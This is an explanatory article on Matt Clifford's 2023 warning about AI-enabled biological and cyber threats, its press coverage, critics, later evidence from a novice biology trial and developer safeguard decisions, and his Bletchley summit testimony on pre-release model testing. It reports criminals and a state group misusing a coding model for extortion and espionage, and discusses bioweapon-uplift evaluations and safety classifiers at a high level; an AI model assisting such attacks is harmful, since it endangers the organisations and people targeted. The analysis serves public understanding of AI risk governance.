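# Matt Clifford's Public Statements on AI Risk, Including the 2023 Two-Year Warning

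## The June 2023 TalkTV interview, the headlines and the clarification

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who has advised two prime ministers on artificial intelligence. He joined Anthropic, an American AI company, in September 2026. In June 2023 he said on television that the AI models he expected within two years could enable cyber and biological threats that could kill many people. News outlets in several countries carried the remark, and Clifford then said the headlines did not reflect his views.

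Clifford and Alice Bentinck had founded Entrepreneurs First, a firm that helps people find co-founders and invests in the companies they start. At the time, he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research that, according to his website, is loosely modelled on the American agency DARPA. He was also advising the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government body for work on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government intended this role to last only until it found a chair for the taskforce, and it appointed Ian Hogarth later in June (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). The taskforce grew into what is now the AI Security Institute.

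On 30 May, six days before the interview, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give "the risk of extinction" from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google.

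Discussions of AI risks usually separate misuse from loss of control. Misuse means people using an AI system to do deliberate harm, for example in a cyber or biological attack. Loss of control means an advanced system acting against human intentions when nobody can correct it. Existential risk is defined by how bad the outcome is, whatever its cause. It covers human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects, but not a disaster that kills millions and leaves the rest to recover.

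### What Clifford said

Clifford appeared on *First Edition*, a programme on the British channel TalkTV, on Monday 5 June. Tom Newton Dunn interviewed him, according to *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts U.K. government advisor*, an article in the Canadian investment magazine Mugglehead. The fullest record of his answers is a Press Association report, which The Irish Times published as *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*.

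Clifford used the industry's division between near-term and long-term risks, a division he would reject by the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November. He called the near-term risks "actually pretty scary" and gave two examples of misuse, saying people could use AI "today to create new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyberattacks. This was in one respect the boldest claim of the interview, because it was about the models of June 2023 rather than future, more capable ones. He gave no instance of such misuse and did not say how much uplift AI would provide, meaning how much more someone could do with it than with other available tools. Someone with a recipe would also still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work to make a weapon.

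Clifford made the remark that became news after he was asked what percentage chance he would give that AI could wipe out humanity. He answered, "I think it is not zero." He then returned to biological weapons and cyberattacks, saying there could be threats "that could kill many humans – not all humans". He based this on "where we would expect models to be in two years' time".

Clifford's wording was fairly careful for live television. He described what the AI systems of mid-2025 might make possible, and did not say that anyone would have died by then. The deaths would result from people choosing to use weapons or carry out attacks. He explicitly excluded extinction from this claim.

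He did not explain on air why he had picked two years, beyond calling the recent rate of progress "pretty striking" (quoted in The National, a UAE newspaper). His evidence to the UK Parliament that November suggests the reasoning. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, its best model, in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of about $60 million, and Clifford expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion. If this was also his thinking in June, he based the two years on the spending planned for the next generation of models. He offered no estimate of how hard it is to make a pathogen.

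Clifford was more reserved about superintelligence. He took the signatories of the extinction statement to be talking about "what happens once we effectively create a new species", an intelligence greater than that of humans. He said a forecast that computers would surpass human intelligence within two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum", which placed it among the fastest forecasts without endorsing it. He added, however, that AI systems were becoming more capable at an increasing rate. The phrase "not zero" gives neither a number nor a date, and is consistent with any chance of extinction from one in a million to one in three or higher.

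Directly after the sentence about many humans, Clifford said that the focus should be on knowing how to control these models, "because right now we don't". Mugglehead also quotes him as saying he was kept up at night by the fact that the builders of the most capable systems "freely admit that they don't understand exactly how" those systems come to behave as they do. "Control" here could mean stopping a model from helping a terrorist or stopping it from acting on its own. Clifford did not say which he meant, and a viewer who had just heard about mass deaths could easily have taken him to mean that the machines would do the killing.

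Clifford called for global regulation because rules in only one country would not be enough. The National reported that he wanted Russia and China to hear the message too, and that he compared the moment to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people found it easy to dismiss a warning about something unfamiliar. He mentioned two years again, this time as a deadline for governments. According to DailyAI's *UK AI task force adviser warns about AI threat to humanity* (2023), they had "two years to get in place a framework" for controlling and regulating very large models. He also said that if things went right, AI might cure diseases, make the economy more productive and help it become carbon neutral.

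### What the headlines did with it

"Two years" had referred to three things: when Clifford expected models that could help people kill on a large scale, the early end of the forecasts for superhuman AI, and the time governments had left to build a framework. With room for about ten words, most headline writers linked the two years to whichever danger sounded worst.

The Press Association's report was the closest to what Clifford said. The radio station LBC (2023) published it online at 23:14 that evening under the same headline that The Irish Times used, to the effect that technology could help produce killer weapons within two years. "Help produce" implies that a person is using the technology. The headline is milder than Clifford's own statement, because he had said people could already do this.

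The Independent ran the headline *AI could 'kill many humans' within two years, warns Sunak adviser*. The quoted words are Clifford's, but the headline presents AI itself as the killer, omits the weapons, and applies the two years to the killing instead of the models. The article included his full sentence, with the words "not all humans". In a picture caption, the newspaper also reported that he had warned that AI "poses 'existential risk'", a phrase he had used to explain what other people were worried about.

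Mugglehead's headline concerned a separate claim, that AI "may outsmart people within two years". It said Clifford "predicts" this, although he had placed that forecast at the bullish end of the range. The broadcaster Global went further in a programme note, *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans'*, warning that AI could overtake human intelligence and kill many people, both within two years. Clifford's claim about deaths required only better versions of the models then available and somebody willing to misuse them, but the note would lead readers to suppose that the deaths follow from superior intelligence.

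According to *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (Orlowski, 2023), the most dramatic version was on the front page of The Times, which read "two years to save the world". This wording merges the deadline for a regulatory framework with the fear of extinction, although Clifford had said only that the risk of extinction was "not zero".

Verdict, a business technology site, erred in the opposite direction, reporting that Clifford saw a "zero" percentage chance of AI wiping out the whole of humanity. The Press Association quoted him as saying the chance was "not zero". The agency's version is much more credible, because it quoted a complete sentence while Verdict quoted a single word, and a missing "not" would explain the difference. It also fits better with the rest of the interview, in which Clifford stressed that nobody knew how to control the models. He would have had little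 reason to stress this if he were certain that extinction could not happen. The Independent also printed the "not zero" sentence, but its passage matches the agency's text almost word for word, so it hardly counts as separate confirmation.

### The clarification

Clifford said on Twitter that the headlines based on the interview did not reflect his views, according to the IET, the British engineers' professional body. In a longer quotation published by Verdict, he wrote that "short and long-term risks of AI are real" and that it was right "to think hard and urgently about mitigating them", but that the subject had "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance" which people needed to be able to communicate.

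As far as these reports show, Clifford withdrew nothing he had said in the interview, including the two-year claim about biological and cyber threats and his "not zero" remark. He disowned the headlines but reaffirmed that the risks were real and urgent, and Verdict's reporter understood his message as a restatement of the interview.

The complaint was fair against most of the headlines. Clifford had not predicted that AI would outsmart people in two years, said that the world had two years to save itself, or forecast that anybody would be dead by June 2025. The complaint is much weaker against the Press Association's headline, and The Independent's is somewhere in between, because every word it quoted is in the transcript. The clarification was also only partly successful as a correction. Clifford was right to point to nuance, but he would have cleared up more by saying that he had meant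 people misusing models, and what would become possible rather than what would happen, than by referring to a wide range of views.

Clifford also contributed to the confusion. Asked about extinction, he brought up mass killing and immediately followed it with a sentence about control. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed the extinction statement, had a similar experience the week before and was harder on himself. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that the coverage had surprised him because he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as placing AI with pandemics and nuclear war among the risks worth taking seriously without panic. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". Clifford's account of what the signatories meant, a new species cleverer than humans, was therefore not true of all of them.

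### The critics

The government neither endorsed the warning nor rejected it. Reporters asked about it on 6 June, and Sunak's spokesman replied that ministers were "not complacent" about the risks and that AI also offered significant opportunities. On the same day Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy, told an industry conference that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good AI was already doing in medical research and on climate change. That was a fair point against the headlines, but less so against Clifford, who had said much the same about disease and carbon on air.

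Sharper criticism came from people who were responding to the extinction statement and the alarm around it, and who did not mention Clifford. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should be concerned about the "real harms" that companies and the people in them were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation that runs the messaging app Signal, told a Berlin audience on the day of Clifford's interview that there was no evidence of AI being "on the brink of malevolent superintelligence". Fortune reported that she also suspected that talk of distant threats diverts attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance. The investor Marc Andreessen, who disagreed with her about nearly everything else, called the existential-risk camp "non-scientific" and feared that the regulation it wanted would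 protect a cartel of approved companies from competition.

The argument about superintelligence does not refute Clifford's two-year claim, which did not depend on superintelligence. The argument about diverted attention does apply to him, though this is easy to miss because he and Whittaker used similar terms for different things. Clifford's "near-term risks" were bioweapons and cyberattacks, while Whittaker's near-term harms were things that companies were already doing to people. A politician could take his risks seriously and never address her harms. The organisers of the extinction statement had a partial answer, which was that one need not choose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed misinformation and bias among the other risks that had to be addressed. A government with one new taskforce may not be able to address them all at once. Andreessen's worry about cartels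 also applies to Clifford, who wanted global regulation whatever the danger turned out to be.

Orlowski, a columnist, did name Clifford in the online magazine *Spiked* that December, as one of the advisers who had led Westminster into a "giant work of collaborative science fiction". He complained that politicians had come to fear artificial general intelligence, which did not exist and perhaps never would, while existing language models kept inventing facts. He cited Stanford research in which GPT-4 was wrong in 59 per cent of clinical situations and gave potentially lethal advice in 7 per cent. He also argued that fretting about AI had become a mark of high status, and that some $500 million from supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, had funded the policy world's obsession.

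Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Clifford, because Orlowski was responding to the front-page headline. He quotes "two years to save the world" as Clifford's own warning and then attacks the idea of a godlike machine, which Clifford had kept separate from his two-year claim. Calling Clifford a doom-monger also doesn't fit well with his job that spring, which Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, described as working out how foundation models could support the British economy. Orlowski's point about errors is stronger than his presentation of it. A model that gives a doctor wrong answers more than half the time would presumably give a would-be poisoner many wrong answers too, which is a good reason to doubt what Clifford said about the models of 2023. The point has less force against his claim about the models of 2025, which Clifford expected to be better. Status and money might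 explain why a belief spreads, but they have no bearing on whether it is true. Orlowski's article mixes the evaluation of particular risks with the politics of risk, which Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, asked both sides of the quarrel to keep apart.

The most senior objection came on 6 June, the day after the interview, when Neil Lawrence wrote to Chloe Smith, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. He was professor of machine learning at Cambridge, a member of the government's AI Council and interim chair of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Lawrence (2023) was concerned at "the steer which the wider public debate has now taken" and warned the minister against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". He mentioned neither Clifford nor TalkTV, and may have been responding to other coverage, since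 there had been a week of headlines about extinction. He wanted the government to keep to its White Paper on AI, which would give existing regulators the powers to deal with the technology, and to use remedies already put forward, including the Online Safety Bill, a bill on digital markets and competition, and a standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms.

What Clifford said in the interview partly answers the charge of simplistic narratives. His two-year claim was about misuse, and he had said "not all humans" to distinguish it from extinction. The measures Lawrence lists deal with online content, market power, data and transparency, and it is hard to see how any of them would stop someone from using a model to plan a biological attack. But Clifford had also declined to rule out extinction and had said that nobody knew how to control the models. The two men disagreed about regulation.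 Lawrence trusted Britain's existing regulators to deal with problems as they emerged, while Clifford thought that national rules would not be enough and that governments had about two years to agree on something larger.

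## How the two-year warning compares with what happened

The two-year period in Clifford's warning ended on 5 June 2025. Whether the warning came true depends on how one interprets it. On the narrowest reading, he said that AI models would by then be capable of contributing to attacks that kill many people. On a stronger reading, he predicted that such attacks would happen. Some headlines suggested a third reading, that AI would have surpassed human intelligence.

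### What Clifford asserted

Clifford said only what AI models "could" do, not whether anyone with murderous intentions would use them or succeed. He also did not adopt the two-year timescale for machines overtaking people.

Clifford's warning is hard to score because he said "could" without giving a probability, and "could" is compatible with both a 5 per cent and a 60 per cent chance. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is (p − o)², where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event is a mass-casualty attack with AI's help by June 2025, which did not happen, a 5 per cent forecast gets an excellent score of 0.0025, while a 60 per cent forecast gets 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering "50 per cent" to everything.

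Clifford also defined the capability loosely. He put no number on "many" and did not say how much a model would have to contribute. If any contribution counts, his claim was already true when he made it, because even a search engine can contribute to an attack. A more useful test is whether the models of mid-2025 gave people meaningful help beyond what the internet alone offered.

Any warning is also hard to score because people may act on it. The Irish Times reported Clifford's concern that AI systems could become uncontrollable unless governments regulated AI producers globally. If developers add safeguards in response to such warnings and no attack follows, we can infer little about what the models could have done. Tests with the safeguards switched off are more informative.

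### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

One such test in biology began three weeks after the deadline. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people in Massachusetts to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models, which were the ones Clifford had been forecasting, included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was added in August. They ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

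The participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, which together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instructions for the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

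That measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in that task was significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they added a statistical model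 that pooled the tasks. The estimated average benefit was about 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

Participants with AI lost some faith in it between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, which a novice would struggle to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

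The trial had too few successes to settle the main question. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was also easier than a real plot in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they could not study the subject outside their sessions, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined group could take longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

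For Clifford's warning, the trial is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot of mid-2025 could turn an amateur into a maker of biological weapons. About 95 per cent of the people with AI failed, even though their laboratory had been stocked for them. The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate increase in risk, because a benefit of 1.4 times, or even 2.6 times, fits the data. Even a modest increase could matter when a single success would be a catastrophe. The trial also gives no direct evidence about people who already have training. Experts can discard a model's bad suggestions and ask better follow-up questions, which Hong and colleagues suggest may be why trained scientists have got more out of AI than the trial's novices did.

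### What the developers decided in 2025

The companies that built these models were less sure that novices could safely use them unsupervised. In May 2025, just before Clifford's deadline, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. The company had concluded that its previous model did not need these protections. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed them, but its policy allowed it to apply them as a precaution, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The protections include classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was concerned that a model could help someone through an entire weapons project, beyond the help available without a language model, which is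 close to the definition of uplift.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the specific fear was of a novice terrorist making a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. Kaplan said only that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", not that it was dangerous.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July. It treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as having "High" biological and chemical capability, a level it defines as meaningfully helping a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was taking a precaution. Google followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning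 risks*, Google concluded in its safety review that the model may have reached an early-warning threshold for giving significant technical help to people with few resources.

These decisions partly support Clifford. Three competing developers, with access to tests that outsiders did not have, all treated serious biological uplift as a real possibility within about two months of his deadline. Companies can gain from implying that their products are powerful enough to be dangerous, but the safeguards also cost money to run, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. The support is limited mainly because "we cannot rule it out" expresses the developers' uncertainty, the same weakness as Clifford's "could". The trial that summer did not resolve that uncertainty.

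### Cyberattacks and deaths

The evidence in cybersecurity includes real attacks. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November 2025 it described a larger operation, which it had detected that September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people intervening at a handful of decisions.

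Both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used. It has good access to the records, but it is also describing its own success in stopping the attackers. Evidence of the general trend also comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, compared with about a tenth of the time in early 2024.

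Anthropic attributed no deaths to either operation. The extortionist threatened to publish stolen data but did not lock the victims' computers. Locking them would have been more dangerous for a hospital's patients. Clifford had named large cyberattacks, along with biological weapons, as threats that could kill many people, but the harm in these cases was theft, extortion and espionage. To kill on a large scale, an attacker would have to disable something people's lives depend on and keep it disabled.

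By June 2025, nobody had publicly traced a mass killing by biological weapon or cyberattack to help from an AI model. The prediction that such attacks would happen within two years was therefore wrong, but it came from headlines about Clifford's warning, not from Clifford himself.

### The government's forecast for the same period

In October 2023, the UK government produced a more careful forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. It looked about 18 months ahead, so it covered nearly the same period as Clifford's warning. It drew on intelligence assessments as well as published research and left out military uses of AI. It also included a scale that assigns probabilities to words, such as 25 to 35 per cent for "unlikely" and 95 per cent or more for "almost certain".

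The officials ranked the risks differently from Clifford. They expected digital risks, such as hacking, fraud, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse, to be the most likely and to do the most harm by 2025. They thought AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers do things they previously couldn't, and the extortion case is a good example. They also thought it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. They were right, though perhaps by a smaller margin than they expected. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people still had to choose the targets and approve the main steps.

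On weapons, the officials agreed with Clifford that AI could help people assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks. But they added, as he had not on television, that an attacker would still need components, equipment and practical skill gained by doing the work. They noted that these barriers had been falling and that AI might speed this up, but judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. Hong and colleagues' results fit the point about practical skill particularly well, because their participants had the equipment and materials and most still failed.

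The government's version was the better forecast. It ranked the dangers in roughly the order in which they appeared, and several of its statements could have been proved wrong. Its statements on biological weapons were no easier to score than Clifford's, because they also relied on "can" and "could". Officials also warned that "disproportionate public anxiety", resulting from a poor understanding of the technology, might cause the country to miss some of its benefits. The headlines about Clifford's interview four months earlier were a fair example of how that could happen.

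### Where models stand in late 2026

The strongest support for Clifford's claim about capability came after his deadline. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had not been ready to make that judgement in May 2025. The *System Card* also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

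Anthropic tested the successor, Mythos 5.2, with teams that included specialists in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's November system card, quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with an earlier model. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise, 13 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic complained of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new an idea was. The models therefore save experts a great deal of time on reading and analysis but are less useful for deciding which plan would work.

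Models look more capable on written tests. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. This was only about three points better than GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model did worse on two other biology tests. By the time of the 2025 trial, models were already beating experts on some tests of this kind, but they helped novices only modestly in the trial. A high score should therefore not count as proof that someone could make a weapon.

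In cybersecurity the change is clearer. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", the highest level in its framework (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026). In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and wrote working code to exploit them. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November, along with "High" for biology, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). These ratings describe what a model can do before safeguards restrict it, and do not show that anyone has used either model to cause mass casualties.

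Clifford's claim about capability therefore looks right in direction but probably somewhat early. If "contribute" means giving some useful help, the models of mid-2025 easily met the standard. If it means substantially helping a novice towards a biological weapon, developers could not rule out that their models did this, and the best experiment did not find that they did. Anthropic was willing to affirm something close to this stronger claim by September 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. The evidence is weaker for his remark that people could already use AI in this way in June 2023, and by that November he regarded the models then available as low risk.

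The claim that AI would surpass human intelligence by mid-2025 was false as a general statement. Models that summer could outscore biologists on written questions and still give a student the wrong list of materials. The claim is more contested for late 2026. In testing before their release that November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Yet in its September system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 "well below" its own researchers and engineers at AI research. Mowshowitz thinks the company is understating how much its models now contribute to that research, and cites an estimate by METR, an independent testing organisation, that AI has made the research about 1.9 times as fast. Clifford judged well in putting the two-year forecast at the bullish end of the range.

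## Clifford's account of AI safety at the Bletchley Park summit

Clifford helped organise the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after his TalkTV interview. The summit brought together 28 countries, the European Union, AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Sunak had chosen Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, to prepare for it as his representatives, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*.

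On 8 November, two days before that job ended, Clifford explained the thinking behind the summit to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), records his views much more fully than the June interview. Emran Mian, the civil servant in charge of digital technologies, appeared with him and answered most of the questions about legislation.

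### The case for testing before release

Clifford expected investment in the models of 2024 to increase 10- to 100-fold, a jump unlike any he had seen in 12 years of investing in technology. He argued that more investment produced more capable models, but that neither governments nor developers could predict what a particular model would be able to do, especially in a specific field. By default, a very wide range of people would be able to use it, including some "who may wish us harm". He concluded that governments should help test the most powerful models before their release.

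The conclusion depends on every step of the argument. If developers could predict a model's abilities, governments could set rules before training began. If only a few trusted people could use the model, there would be time to discover a dangerous ability and deal with it. When neither is the case, the safest time to check for dangerous abilities is after training and before release.

OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, mostly by itself. Clifford called this responsible but gave two reasons why it would not be enough in future. First, private companies did not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them. Second, OpenAI had no serious competitor at the time, whereas every month it spent testing its next model would be a month without customers.

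He gave the MPs no measurements linking specific amounts of spending to specific dangers. This matters less because he was arguing for tests, and uncertainty about what a model can do is a reason to test it. He was probably early again in describing late 2023 as "the calm before the storm" that new models would bring in 2024, since Anthropic did not apply its stricter biological protections until May 2025.

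Clifford also said that governments should test models in the form the public would get. If customers could fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), testers should be able to as well. The UK had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up the model itself, because most of the participating companies did not plan to release them to the public. Its access agreements also stopped developers from training later models on the testers' questions, so that questions about bombs, for example, could not teach those models about them.

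### Open models and China

This kind of testing is more urgent for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Clifford told the committee that supporters valued their transparency and did not want a few American companies to control the technology, while opponents saw "irreversible proliferation", because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. He did not take a side, but his own argument suggests caution, since testing before release matters most when the developer cannot undo the release.

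In a later interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Clifford said the two camps talked past each other because they did not say which threat they had in mind. People who compare open models to Linux, an operating system that many programmers inspect for flaws, are thinking about the security of the software itself. The comparison does not address the worry that a criminal will use the model's abilities. He also doubted that Meta, then the best-known producer of open models, was acting on principle, saying that "open is a great strategy when you're behind".

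Clifford defended inviting China to the summit, a decision some in Sunak's own party disliked. He had gone to Beijing to prepare for the summit and found that researchers there listed much the same risks as those in the West, including biological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. China signed the summit's declaration and supported a scientific report on AI risks under the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but did not take part in the session on testing. When the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked whether there had been a disagreement, Clifford said there had not. He said that Chinese and Western companies did not serve each other's customers, and that the tests were too intrusive to share with a country outside the West's security partnerships.

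This was much less than the global regulation he had called for in June. He told ChinaTalk that the organisers had always expected the global layer to be "thin" and that the layer among Western countries was "thick". He thought even the thin layer might have been impossible six months later, because China still felt behind in AI in November and had a reason to talk. He told MPs that China would probably never join the same testing regime, though its standards might come to resemble the West's.

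### What Clifford meant by safety

Clifford now separated two ideas he had combined in June under the word "control". To him, safety meant first knowing what powerful systems can do, who has access to those abilities and how to limit that access. It also meant that a system should do what its user intends.

These two meanings can conflict. A model that faithfully does what its user wants is more dangerous if the user is a terrorist, so success on the second makes the first more important. The second is also narrower than what most researchers mean by loss of control. Clifford came closer to the usual meaning in *What does the future of AI look like?*, a set of answers the government published the week after the summit. There he spoke of systems that act against "our values and intentions", where "our" seems to mean society's.

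Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, asked whether bias counted as a safety risk. Clifford said he thought it did, and he also included misinformation and election interference. At Bletchley, the government's researchers had shown a model giving less ambitious career advice to people whose questions contained hints that they were working class. That fits his second meaning fairly well, since people who ask for career advice do not intend to get a worse answer because of their background. But he also called the question of whether this was a safety issue "semantics", and he listed the status of bias among the matters the countries still disagreed on.

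### "Relatively low" risk

Clifford told the committee that the risk from "today's models" was "relatively low". He said it was an open question whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from beginning to end. In June he had said that people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons.

Strictly speaking, both statements can be true. A model could produce a recipe while adding little to the danger, because a recipe alone is not a weapon. "Relatively" implies a comparison, probably with the models he expected in 2024. He introduced the November assessment as "our view", which suggests he was speaking for the government's team, who had spent the months in between studying the models.

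The June and November statements are much harder to reconcile in emphasis. A viewer in June would have concluded that the danger had arrived, and an MP in November that it was still to come. No one on the committee asked Clifford about the difference, and he did not explain it. The November version deserves more weight because he gave it after months of work on the subject and it agrees better with the later evidence, including the 2025 laboratory trial in which most novices failed even with much better models.

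Clifford consistently said that he did not expect human-level AI "next year or the year after", but that very intelligent people in the field thought it quite possible within the decade. He did not think it mattered whether such a system would be conscious, because a person killed by a robot or discriminated against by a hiring program is harmed either way.

### Safety as a condition of adoption

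People often asked Clifford why an investor in start-ups was emphasising safety instead of innovation. He told the committee that "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI", evidently meaning that people would not adopt AI they thought unsafe. Tracey Crouch, another Conservative MP, had just said she found the potential harms quite frightening, and he took this as an example of the problem.

This is doubtful as a general rule. By Clifford's own account, consumers and businesses were already using powerful systems such as ChatGPT, and they had not waited for a government to test them. The argument is stronger for hospitals, schools and other places where one serious failure could make the public reject the technology.

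Clifford's rule for deciding whom to test was that a company "building something unusually powerful" should face "unusual scrutiny". The summit's communiqué, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), similarly assigns developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

Suppose a ten-person firm sells software that sorts job applications using a model from OpenAI. Under Clifford's approach, OpenAI and the government test the model for extreme risks, and nobody tests the small firm. OpenAI pays for its own testing and for any delay to its sales, though it may pass some of these costs on to the firm through its prices. Taxpayers pay for the government's part, for which ministers had committed £100 million over two financial years. Clifford said that demanding the same checks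 from small firms would be "a huge risk", because then only big developers could afford to compete.

The firm still has to obey the laws on discrimination and data protection, but testing whether a model helps with biological weapons doesn't show whether the software marks down applicants from poor areas. If the firm fine-tunes the model on its old hiring decisions, it creates a version that nobody in government has examined. Mian acknowledged that a small business might know too little about a model's training data or biases, and that liability could "end up in the wrong place". He thought contracts between the two companies would usually deal with this.

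Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reported that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, had suggested shortly before the summit that many large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open models. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Clifford answered that the summit's approach burdened the largest corporations and spared the small ones.

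That answer is good for the ten-person firm but less good for a new company that wants to build a rival to OpenAI's model, because a rich incumbent can more easily afford testing. Clifford recognised that the market was concentrated and told MPs that how to address this was unresolved. His own business invested in the kind of start-up that his rule would leave alone, though he was open about this and the rule may still be right.

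### The MPs' objections

The committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but the government had left it out of its legislative programme the day before the hearing. Clark thought Parliament would not have another chance until 2025. He pointed to the United States, where the White House was already giving federal agencies detailed instructions on uses of AI such as facial matching and tenant screening. When he asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes, Mian did not know.

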